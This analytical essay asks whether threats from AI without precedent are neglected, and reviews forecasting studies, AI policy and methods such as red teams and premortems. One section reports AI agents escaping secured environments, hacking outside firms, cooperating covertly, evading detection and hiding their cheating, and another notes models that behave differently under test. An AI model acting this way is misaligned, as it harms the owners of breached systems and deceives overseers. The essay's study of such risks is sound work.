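On the same podcast, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligent system to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run for a century or more without a single serious fault. He added that people can recover from an ordinary security failure but not from extinction.

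LeCun and Yampolskiy disagree about what AI should be compared to. Engineers learned to build safe jet engines partly by studying engines that had failed, and each failure left plenty of people alive to study it. LeCun's comparison therefore works if the early failures of AI are small and visible enough to learn from. Whether they will be is a question about the technology that people can investigate.

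Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most detailed case for doubts of this kind. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools and to trust them with important work. They think people can keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and fail-safes, even if the AI systems are imperfect. They also question the story of an AI that is told to make paper clips and seizes the world's resources to do it. They argue that a system that took instructions so literally would fail at much smaller tasks, and nobody would give it that much power.

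The weak point in this objection is an assumption rather than a failure of imagination. The objection assumes that a dangerous system would reveal its faults while it was still weak, but a system that behaved well only when watched could pass the early tests and gain more power.

Narayanan and Kapoor do make one argument from precedent. In a 2024 essay, they objected to governments using estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They argued that no past events are similar enough to provide a base rate and no theory is good enough to calculate the probability from, so forecasters are putting numbers on their impressions. They concluded that the probability is too uncertain to guide policy, not that it is low. A low probability would not follow, because a technology with no record provides almost no evidence either way.

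### Skynet

If people neglect dangers they find hard to picture, we should expect them to neglect AI takeover less than most. In the Terminator films, a military computer called Skynet becomes self-aware and starts a nuclear war. Agar and Vilaça (2025) argue in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats* that Skynet has a kind of charisma, which makes people worry about it more than the evidence justifies. They distinguish worry that rises because of new evidence from worry that rises for other reasons, such as a gripping film. They think the arrival of ChatGPT justified a little more worry about superintelligence, but that some of the increase came from Hollywood.

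Psychologists have found that a detailed story can make an event seem more likely than it should. Yudkowsky describes a study of two groups of professional analysts at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in the coming year. The other estimated the chance that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would then break off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can never be more likely than one of them alone. A film about an AI takeover adds many such details, which could make its story seem more likely than it should.

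But films can also make a danger easier to dismiss. A critic can dismiss a scenario as science fiction without finding any fault in it. Yudkowsky thought films might also mislead people because the world is usually saved in them. Agar and Vilaça took no measurements, so they can't show which effect is stronger. They also didn't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is, and without an estimate it is hard to say that people worry about it too much.

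Films may have a clearer effect on which dangers people discuss. An expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because writers have told such vivid stories about it, but that the easiest story to tell may not describe the greatest risk.

### What the public worries about

Agar and Vilaça feared that Skynet would distract people from climate change, because people can worry about only so much. Critics of the extinction warnings have similarly complained that the warnings distract people from harms AI is already causing.

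In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the critics' claim about distraction in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The participants lived in the United States and Britain, according to DIZH, a digital research programme run by Zurich's universities. They read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present effects on society or emphasised its benefits. They were much more worried about immediate harms than about existential ones. Reading headlines about catastrophe increased their worry about it without reducing their worry about immediate harms.

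This is good evidence against the idea that worry about one AI risk reduces worry about another, at least over the short span of an experiment. Hoes and Gilardi did not test whether fear of AI reduces concern about climate change.

The experiments are less helpful on the question of precedent. People may rank immediate harms higher because such harms have already happened and come easily to mind, or because they reasonably judge biased software to be more likely than human extinction. But the effect of the headlines shows that people can become more worried about an AI catastrophe even though none has occurred.

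In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) examine why warnings of extinction had not produced a lasting public movement. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot connect extinction with their own lives. Only the last of these resembles the problem of precedent. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. A test of messages cannot show how likely people think extinction is, because a message can fail to move people who already believe it.

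### What forecasters expected

In a survey in late 2023, 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. This suggests that respondents did not generally dismiss the possibility, but most of the researchers invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

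The largest forecasting study was a tournament held a year earlier, which ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, it ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 89 experts on various dangers and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made their own forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to persuade each other.

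The median superforecaster put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 per cent. Both groups thought AI more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction, although countries have used nuclear weapons and have come close to using them again. This suggests that the superforecasters did not dismiss AI simply because it had no precedent. They usually start from a base rate, which is zero for extinction caused by a technology, but if they had followed only the historical record, they would probably have ranked nuclear war above AI.

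In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the first forecasts whose outcomes were known. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve.

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Their score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Their score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
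| Their score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI badly, and the superforecasters did worse. If the four results had been independent of each other, the superforecasters' figures would have put the chance of all four at about 1 in 32,000:

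0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003

Somebody who misjudges the general pace of AI will get all four wrong, so it is fairer to count them as one large mistake than as four.

Lack of precedent is a poor explanation for the mistake, because AI systems had been improving on such tests for years. It also doesn't explain why the same people overestimated other new technologies. The median superforecaster expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Experts expected more change than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about carbon capture.

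Over all 38 questions that the Forecasting Research Institute could score, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The rule did well partly because many of the questions were about whether unlikely events would happen within a few years. It would also have done well on similar questions about terrorism asked in August 2001, so its accuracy doesn't show that unprecedented events won't happen.

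### Faster progress and the chance of extinction

It is tempting to conclude that people who were wrong about AI progress must also be wrong about extinction. But a forecast of extinction combines several judgements:

P(extinction) = P(very capable AI) × P(loss of control, given such AI) × P(extinction, given loss of control)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster puts the first probability at 30 per cent and the other two at 10 per cent each. The chance of extinction is then 0.3 per cent. If the forecaster raises the first figure to 90 per cent because of rapid progress, the chance of extinction triples but is still only 0.9 per cent. A forecaster who already expected very capable AI would have even less reason to change the estimate.

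People worried about AI can reply that faster progress leaves less time to make the systems safe, which would raise the second probability too. This is plausible, but it needs its own evidence, because mathematics test scores do not measure how well people can control AI. A large mistake about AI should also make forecasters less confident in their other judgements about it, but the mistake alone does not show whether their estimates of extinction risk are too low or too high.

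The Forecasting Research Institute found that the correlations between forecasters' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. The results so far therefore give little reason to trust either the more worried or the less worried forecasters more about extinction.

### Sceptics and worriers in the same room

In 2023 the institute tried to find out why the two sides disagreed so much. It recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and had them read each other's arguments and debate for several weeks. Neither group had changed its estimate much by the end, when the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20 per cent among the worried group and 0.12 per cent among the sceptics.

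The worried group and the sceptics disagreed less about the distant future. Asked about a broader set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, over the next 1,000 years, the worried group gave a median probability of 40 per cent and the sceptics 30 per cent. The sceptics mostly doubted that such outcomes would happen soon, rather than dismissing them as fantasy.

One of their reasons was that the world usually changes slowly, so they wanted strong evidence before expecting a sudden break. This appeal to precedent is broader and more defensible than the objection that AI has never destroyed humanity. It draws on a long record of predicted upheavals that came late or never happened. The worried group thought this record was a poor guide to machines that could themselves do most of the work of changing the world. The study can't show how common these reasons are, because it had only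 22 participants and the institute had chosen them for their strong views.

### Which forms of the failure apply

Absence does not fit the famous scenarios. Writers have described machines turning on their makers for more than a century, and the word "robot" comes from a Czech play of 1920 in which they do so. Nobody can list the scenarios that everyone has missed, but the podcast study allows a rough guess at how incomplete one collection of ideas is. The pessimistic side of the catalogue has 115 entries divided among 32 kinds of argument, and 13 of those kinds appear only once. A rule that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good devised for such collections estimates the chance that the next entry will be of a new kind:

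13/115 ≈ 11%

If Fridman interviewed more people like his earlier guests, about one in nine of their pessimistic arguments might be new to the catalogue. The estimate depends on how finely the researchers divided the arguments, and not every argument describes a separate route to catastrophe. The estimate also leaves out ideas that would never occur to this kind of guest. Bareis and colleagues complain that few papers consider institutions and infrastructure, which suggests one place to look for such ideas.

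Some people do dismiss catastrophic AI scenarios because they have no precedent. The "purely hypothetical" label is an example, and so is Andreessen's third premise if "extraordinary" means only "new". LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor also reject or doubt the scenarios, but they give reasons that others can examine. Whether they are right or have failed in imagination depends on whether those reasons are sound.

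The claim that people underestimate AI has the strongest evidence, but that evidence covers only the speed of AI progress, which forecasters clearly underestimated. Nobody can show that they also underestimated the size of the danger. Whether governments and companies have failed to act depends on what they have done, so forecasts and surveys can't settle it.

### Telling neglect from reasoned doubt

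Reasoned sceptics and people who reject AI catastrophe because it has no precedent will both give it a low probability. More surveys that collect only that number will not distinguish the two groups, but other kinds of data could.

Researchers could ask people for the probability of each step as well as the overall probability. Suppose somebody gives three steps chances of 50, 20 and 10 per cent, which multiply to 1 per cent, but puts the overall chance at 0.01 per cent, a hundred times lower. People usually overestimate the chance that several things will all happen, so that tendency could not explain the gap. To check whether the gap was peculiar to AI, the researchers would need to ask the same people about a familiar danger with a similar number of steps, such as a dam failure. A much larger gap for AI would suggest that people were giving a lower estimate because the danger was unfamiliar.

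An experiment could test the effect of precedent by having two groups read about a fictional technology, with the same engineering evidence and accident statistics. One group would also read a vivid account of one accident already included in the statistics. The account adds no information about the risk, so if that group gave higher risk estimates, the cause would be having an example in mind.

It would also help to ask sceptics whether they accept predictions of AI's benefits. Six of the optimistic arguments that Truong and colleagues catalogued hold that advanced AI will help to solve problems such as nuclear war and climate change, which would also be unprecedented. Anyone who accepts those predictions but demands a precedent for the harmful ones applies the standard selectively. The same goes for people who are certain of the harms but want proof of the benefits.

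Finally, researchers could ask both sides to write down in advance what would change their minds, and then check whether it does. If they disagree about whether AI systems would hide their intentions, careful tests that show systems doing so should make the sceptics more worried, and repeated tests that find nothing should make the other side less worried. A sceptic who can name no finding short of an actual catastrophe is requiring a precedent before taking the risk seriously.

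## How have governments and AI companies handled AI threats without precedent?

The House Intelligence Committee's bipartisan *Review of the 9/11 Commission Report* (2026), published on 31 August, warned that the United States risked another failure of imagination. Most of its 20 recommendations are about how American intelligence agencies share information and divide their work, and only one is chiefly about the dangers of AI. California and the European Union had already gone further by adopting rules that name loss of control over AI. In mid-2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision) broke into other organisations' systems, giving governments a small, real example of a danger they had previously only imagined.

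### Buchanan's comparison with 9/11

Benjamin Buchanan, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who had advised the Biden White House on AI, testified to the committee on 21 July. He recalled the 9/11 Commission's verdict and said that AI "presents, in its own way, a similar kind of challenge", because it is advancing faster than public institutions are adapting to it and because private companies hold the most important information about it.

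The passage is about AI in general, and Buchanan did not mention extinction or loss of control in it. The committee's other quotes from him are about cyberattacks and keeping America's lead over China.

Neither of his reasons is strictly about imagination. Slow adaptation is closer to inaction, and the 9/11 Commission treated information scattered among agencies as a failure of management. With AI, scattered information is also harder to bring together. In 2001 the CIA and the FBI belonged to the same government, and a president could order them to share what they knew, but an AI company may have no duty to tell the government anything unless a law requires it.

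The House Intelligence Committee recommended that intelligence agencies tell private companies more about threats and find out how the companies see them, but it did not propose that AI companies report dangerous behaviour by their own systems.

### An old danger called a black swan

Recommendation 11, "Address 'Black Swan' Risks Posed by AI Advancement", describes the danger that advanced language models could make it much easier for terrorists and other "rogue" actors to build weapons of mass destruction, especially biological ones.

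This danger is not a black swan, which is supposed to lie outside experience. The 9/11 Commission wrote in 2004, in a passage the committee quotes, that the greatest risk of another catastrophic attack would come from terrorists acquiring such weapons. The only new element is that an AI model might supply expertise that terrorists used to lack. Josh Gottheimer, who helped to lead the review, made a similar point at the July hearing. He said that the 2001 attacks had taken years of planning, training camps and dozens of people, and that AI was "collapsing all of that", according to his office's *At Intelligence Committee Hearing to Review 9/11 Commission Findings* (2026).

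The committee proposed little to counter the danger. It asked officials to "carefully consider" how to keep AI tools from terrorists, and asked the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. Gizmodo's *The House Intelligence Committee's Latest 9/11 Report Has a Lot (and Nothing)* estimated that about a tenth of the review was about AI, and mocked it for naming no specific measure that might prevent a disaster. The criticism is fair by the standard of the Commission's four steps against surprise attack. The committee took the first step by imagining how an enemy might use AI, but it did not list warning signs, such as suspicious orders for synthetic DNA, or say what information agencies should collect or which defences they should build.

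The committee never considers loss of control. Its closest remark, that "such a use of a model is difficult to fully control", is about a terrorist using a model.

There are good reasons to put terrorists first. The committee oversees agencies whose main job is to watch foreign adversaries, and a Japanese cult had already killed people with nerve gas. The scientific evidence available early in the year also supported that order. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, judged that current AI systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. It also reported that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

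But people who rank dangers usually mention the ones they rank lower and say why. The committee had space to cover border cameras and the training of congressional staff. Break-ins by AI agents had been in the news since July, and some members of Congress were demanding action on them.

More likely, the committee was looking for attacks. At the meeting to approve the review, its chairman, Rick Crawford, said that the next strategic attack might involve AI, biological threats or "capabilities we have not yet fully contemplated", according to the House Intelligence Committee. Even an attack with an unfamiliar weapon requires an attacker, and the Commission's four steps also begin with an enemy. Asking what enemies might do with AI will turn up bioweapons, cyberattacks and propaganda, but probably not a system that causes harm without anyone having told it to. The committee therefore seems more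 likely to have overlooked loss of control because it didn't fit an old category than to have considered it and ranked it low, although the committee's remit partly excuses the omission.

The House Intelligence Committee also repeated the Commission's call to make imagination routine, but none of the committee's recommendations would create a red team or a permanent unit to think about unfamiliar threats. The committee noted that the director of national intelligence had abolished one such unit, the Strategic Futures Group, in 2025, but it did not recommend restoring the group.

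### The evidence dilemma

Officials who do consider loss of control face what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. AI systems improve quickly, but researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. If officials act too early, they may adopt useless or harmful measures that are hard to undo. If they wait for conclusive evidence, they may leave people unprotected.

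The dilemma is mild for a harm such as fraud using AI-generated video, because researchers can count the victims. For dangers that depend on future systems, they have to rely on theory, modelling and laboratory studies.

Waiting may not produce the missing evidence either. Bengio and colleagues found that tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release. A government that waits for test results may therefore get reassuring ones even if the danger is real.

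In July 2026, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations raised the same problem, warning that once the evidence is clear it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The warning covers only half of the dilemma, because it leaves out the harm of acting on a false alarm. The two reports are not fully independent, because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired one and co-chairs the other.

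The evidence also goes out of date. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025, when AI agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. A year later, agents often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The experts' judgement that AI systems could not yet escape control may have been right at the time, but officials who relied on it in late 2026 were using evidence about older systems.

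### How much evidence should a rule need?

In September 2024, California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Newsom said regulation had to be based on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had urged him to veto the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

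Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other researchers made a more careful version of the argument that year in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. They also proposed four preparatory steps, including classifying the risks and measuring how much AI adds to each.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied that demanding evidence first can make evidence harder to get. They argued that the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published an account of the cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. And a technology can have a clean record before a disaster,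 as the space shuttle did.

The last point is sound, since a short clean record proves very little. Casper and colleagues' historical argument is weaker. They describe how tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research in order to delay regulation, but leave out dangers that faded as scientists learned more, such as the feared epidemics from recombinant DNA. They also point out that five of the seventeen authors had business affiliations that the article did not list. The article should have disclosed these, but they do not make its argument wrong.

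The most useful part of the reply is its distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use, and process rules, which govern how developers work, for example by making them assess risks, keep records or report accidents. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, since these produce the missing evidence.

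Like a cheap study, process rules can be worthwhile even when a danger is too unlikely to justify an expensive defence. But the knowledge they produce helps only if officials use it, and British officials acted on little of what they learned from their pandemic exercises.

Casper and colleagues listed 15 process rules and checked which ones seven governments had adopted by February 2025. The European Union fully met nine, and the United States met one, by having an AI safety institute. The researchers considered the burden on companies small but did not measure it. The rules would work better for some dangers than others. For example, accident reports can warn of a danger only if it causes small accidents first.

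The two sides have since moved closer together. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and Bommasani became a lead writer of their report. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argued that evidence includes predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as well as harms already observed. They noted that experts disagree about how likely severe harms are. They recommended whistleblower protections, outside evaluation of AI models and a system for reporting harmful incidents, and described some of these measures as ways to generate evidence.

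Under that definition, a proposal cannot be rejected solely because no AI catastrophe has happened before. The definition does not specify how strong a simulation or a comparison must be to justify a strict rule, so the two sides would still have to argue about that.

### Harms that rules now name

Three months after the California report, Newsom signed SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models. It defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The incident has to involve a model doing one of three things:

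- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Legislators in the state where many of the largest AI companies are based wrote the third kind of catastrophe into law before anyone had recorded one. The law mainly sets process rules. Large developers have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks. It does not require companies to get permission before releasing a model.

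The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most advanced models to assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also have five days to report a model that copies itself out of their computers. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, and Meta refused.

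AI companies have also written their own frameworks, which describe what abilities would make a model dangerous and how the company would respond. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. Meta's framework of February 2025 covered only cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and critics faulted it for leaving out loss of control. Meta has since added loss of control, and it assessed its Muse Spark model, released in April 2026, under the revised framework.

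Even when a company's framework names a danger, the company can later change what it has promised to do about it. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This may be a realistic response to competition, but it weakens the protection just when several companies are taking risks at once.

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that the insurers AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude some AI-related losses from their policies. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could pay for one very large loss at one company, but not for a single fault that caused thousands of losses at once.

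Before 2001, most American insurers covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies without charging extra. They began to exclude it only after the September 11 attacks cost them tens of billions of dollars. With AI, some insurers have tried to limit their exposure before any comparable loss. Exclusions protect insurers but don't themselves reduce the danger. They might encourage businesses to be more careful, since businesses would have to bear the losses themselves, but they also remove the premiums from which a business could have learned how risky its AI systems were. Exclusions are also not good evidence that insurers expect a catastrophe, since an insurer may exclude a risk simply because it has no record of past losses from which to set a price.

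### Agents outside their limits

In the summer of 2026, the dangers these rules describe became less hypothetical. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from internal environments that were supposed to be secure and hacked into other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI's agents had communicated and worked together beforehand.

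In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026).

Bengio told the UN Security Council in September that the agents had acted against instructions, tried to avoid detection and altered their answers to hide their cheating. He called the threat "unprecedented" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*), although some parts of it had precedents by then.

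| Part of a loss-of-control catastrophe | Had it happened by late 2026? |
|---|---|
| AI agents act against instructions. | Yes |
| They leave the environment meant to contain them. | Yes |
| They cooperate with each other and try to avoid detection. | Yes |
| They damage or break into outsiders' systems. | Yes, on a limited scale |
| People are unable to stop them. | No known case |
| Many people die. | No |

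The incidents show that AI systems sometimes do such things outside laboratory exercises, but they do not establish how often. The nineteen published cases could be a large or a tiny share of the occasions on which agents had the opportunity to misbehave, and companies know only about the cases they have detected.

Both sides of the argument about catastrophe can also cite these incidents. They were early failures that people survived and could study, as Yann LeCun had expected. But agents that try to avoid detection are a poor source of early warnings, and a government that hears of a breach three months late has lost much of the chance to learn from it.

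### Did the incidents change policy?

The American response was limited at first. Hiscott and colleagues report that members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent it from happening again. The White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of the most advanced models but decided not to publish it. There may be good security reasons for withholding it, but outsiders can't check whether it covers loss of control. The House review appeared about two weeks later and did not discuss loss of control.

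California's law, SB 53, may not fit the incidents well. Loss of control is a reportable critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and a breach of a data portal may not hurt anyone. A company must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The legislators imagined a disaster, but they set the threshold so high that smaller failures that might come before it may go unreported.

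Australia reacted more strongly. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reported that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the breach "completely unacceptable". The government began planning tighter control of AI. It treated a small harm as a warning of larger ones, which officials at Fukushima and in Israel had failed to do. But the government may not carry out its plans, and British ministers also asked for new work after Exercise Cygnus. Australia's response will be easier to judge once the government has set out what companies must do and who will check that they do it.

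The European Union already had a law it could use. Since 2 August 2026 it has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Legislators had fixed that date two years earlier, so the powers were not a response to the incidents, though their first use may be. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026). On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly before the end of the month.

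The incidents have changed what officials are doing but have not yet clearly changed the rules. Europe could move towards enforcement within months because it had already named the danger and created the powers, whereas Australia first had to decide what powers it wanted. This is only one comparison, and Europe was also regulating AI for many other reasons.

The EU's AI Act may also have a gap. It exempts research and testing that companies do before they put a model on the market, and The Next Web reports that some lawyers think the law therefore does not cover the incidents. If they are right, the EU's rules for loss of control do not apply to the stage at which the first partial cases occurred. NASA's rules had a similar gap in 1967, when they did not classify a launch rehearsal without fuel as hazardous.

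## Can imagining threats be made routine without exaggerating them?

A reviewer told to think like a misbehaving AI agent might have asked whether the EU's AI Act covers systems a company is still testing. The 9/11 Commission wanted agencies to ask such questions as part of their ordinary work. The best-known methods for doing so are red teams, premortems and scenario exercises. These can help people think of more ways things might go wrong. There is much less evidence that they lead anyone to act differently, and they can also make unlikely dangers seem likely.

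### Red teams

A red team usually works in four steps:

1. An organisation gives a small group the aims and resources of an adversary.
2. The group plans an attack, or carries out a harmless version of one.
3. It reports the weaknesses it finds to somebody with the authority to fix them.
4. The organisation fixes them, and the group tries again.

The Federal Aviation Administration had a red team before 2001, but its warnings had little effect. Zenko, who has written a book on red teams, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that the team consisted of six or seven security experts and began work in 1995. They broke into airliners and consistently smuggled weapons and explosives past screeners. When they reported this, the agency did little to make the airlines improve. Better screening might not have stopped the hijackers of 2001, because the rules then let passengers carry short knives.

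The CIA set up its Red Cell the day after the 9/11 attacks. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, George Tenet told the Red Cell's members to "tell me things that others don't" and to make senior officials uncomfortable. Clement, writing in a CIA journal, describes a small group, mostly analysts, that focused on terrorism at first and later covered most regions and subjects.

American intelligence agencies had tried something similar after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise in 1973. *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War* (Marchio, 2023) describes their failed attempt to make devil's advocacy, deliberately arguing against the prevailing view, a regular part of their work. In 2004 the Sherman Kent Center, a CIA centre that studied intelligence analysis, argued that analysts should question their assumptions continually, instead of using special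 techniques only when they seemed necessary.

It is hard to tell how well the Red Cell has worked. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Team*, a teaching guide to Zenko's book, counts the Red Cell's alternative analyses before the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden as a success. But the analysts whose conclusions the Red Cell was checking already thought bin Laden was probably in the house, and they were right, so the raid's success doesn't show that the Red Cell improved the decision.

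*Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce) found that the agencies had not systematically evaluated the formal methods that analysts use to challenge their own thinking. In a small sample of intelligence publications, the minority that used such methods considered a broader range of outcomes. This is mildly encouraging, but analysts who already think broadly may be more willing to use the methods, and a longer list of outcomes can still leave out the one that happens. The agencies did not pay for the study to continue.

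Organisers can also overrule a red team. In Millennium Challenge, a 2002 American war game, the retired general playing the enemy sank much of the US fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted the enemy's moves. Red teams can also fail to dissent, as in September 2023, when the Israeli army's new red teams largely agreed with the prevailing view of Hamas.

### The premortem

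The psychologist Gary Klein designed the premortem for project teams whose members had doubts but kept quiet about them. As Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes it, the method works like this:

1. The leader explains the plan to the team.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. Each person spends a few minutes writing down every reason for the failure, including those that would normally seem tactless.
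4. The team members take turns to read out one reason each, until they have heard them all.
5. The project manager uses the list to improve the plan.

In one of Klein's examples, a team was developing software for planning military air campaigns. During the premortem, a member who had said nothing in a long earlier meeting pointed out that the software would take hours to run on some of the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it. The premortem required little imagination here, because it mainly gave people a reason to say what they already knew. That might also have helped in 2001, when the people who had thought of aircraft as weapons were scattered among several agencies.

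Klein supported the method with a 1989 study by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote that imagining an event has already happened "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%". Collins points out in *The premortem* that the researchers counted the reasons people gave but did not judge their quality. People who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The extra reasons may have been bad ones, so the study gives no basis for the word "correctly".

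Gallop and Bischoff (2016) did assess quality in a later experiment, which Collins describes. They divided 101 experienced programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either the premortem or ordinary brainstorming. The teams had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to fit a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The premortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and they were better at spotting the serious surprises that had occurred in the real project behind the exercise. This is the best evidence for the method, though only about 20 teams took part and the problem was in their own field.

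Most other experiments have measured confidence. In a 2010 study that Collins summarises, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during a flu outbreak. Imagining that the plan had failed reduced their confidence about twice as much as listing its pros and cons. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, also found a drop in confidence when 53 students considered a university's response to a security breach. Lower confidence is an improvement only if people were overconfident, and these experiments did not test whether the plans would have worked.

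*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 people predicted sports results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems made participants less overconfident, but also more likely to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as luck or the weather. Participants who did premortems were no more likely than the others to do anything to improve their results. An agency with the same habit of blaming outside causes might imagine many enemies and overlook weaknesses in its own security.

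Even when people find a fault in their own plan, they may not correct it. Roose, Lehman and Veinott (2023), in *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, followed ten teams that each spent a year making a computer game. On average, the teams listed 17.8 reasons their project might fail and 16.7 remedies. Many of the reasons involved games being too complicated, but few teams simplified their designs.

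### Scenario exercises

In a scenario exercise, organisers write a detailed account of an imaginary event and give it to the people who would deal with a real one. The participants say what they would do, the organisers add complications, and everyone discusses what went wrong. Somebody then has to turn the lessons into tasks and check that people carry them out.

This last stage is often the weakest, as it was after the British pandemic exercises of 2016. In July 2004, American officials spent five days planning for Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. They had not finished the follow-up work when Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. A House committee that investigated the response called its report *A Failure of Initiative*, contrasting Katrina with the failure of imagination in 2001. That title describes Katrina better than Jensen's study does, which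 blamed a lack of imagination for both failures.

The guide to Zenko's book cites a New York police exercise as a success. The exercise followed the 2008 Mumbai attacks, in which gunmen killed more than 160 people. So the police were rehearsing for a kind of attack that had just happened elsewhere, at a time when officials are most likely to listen.

### Why a good story seems likely

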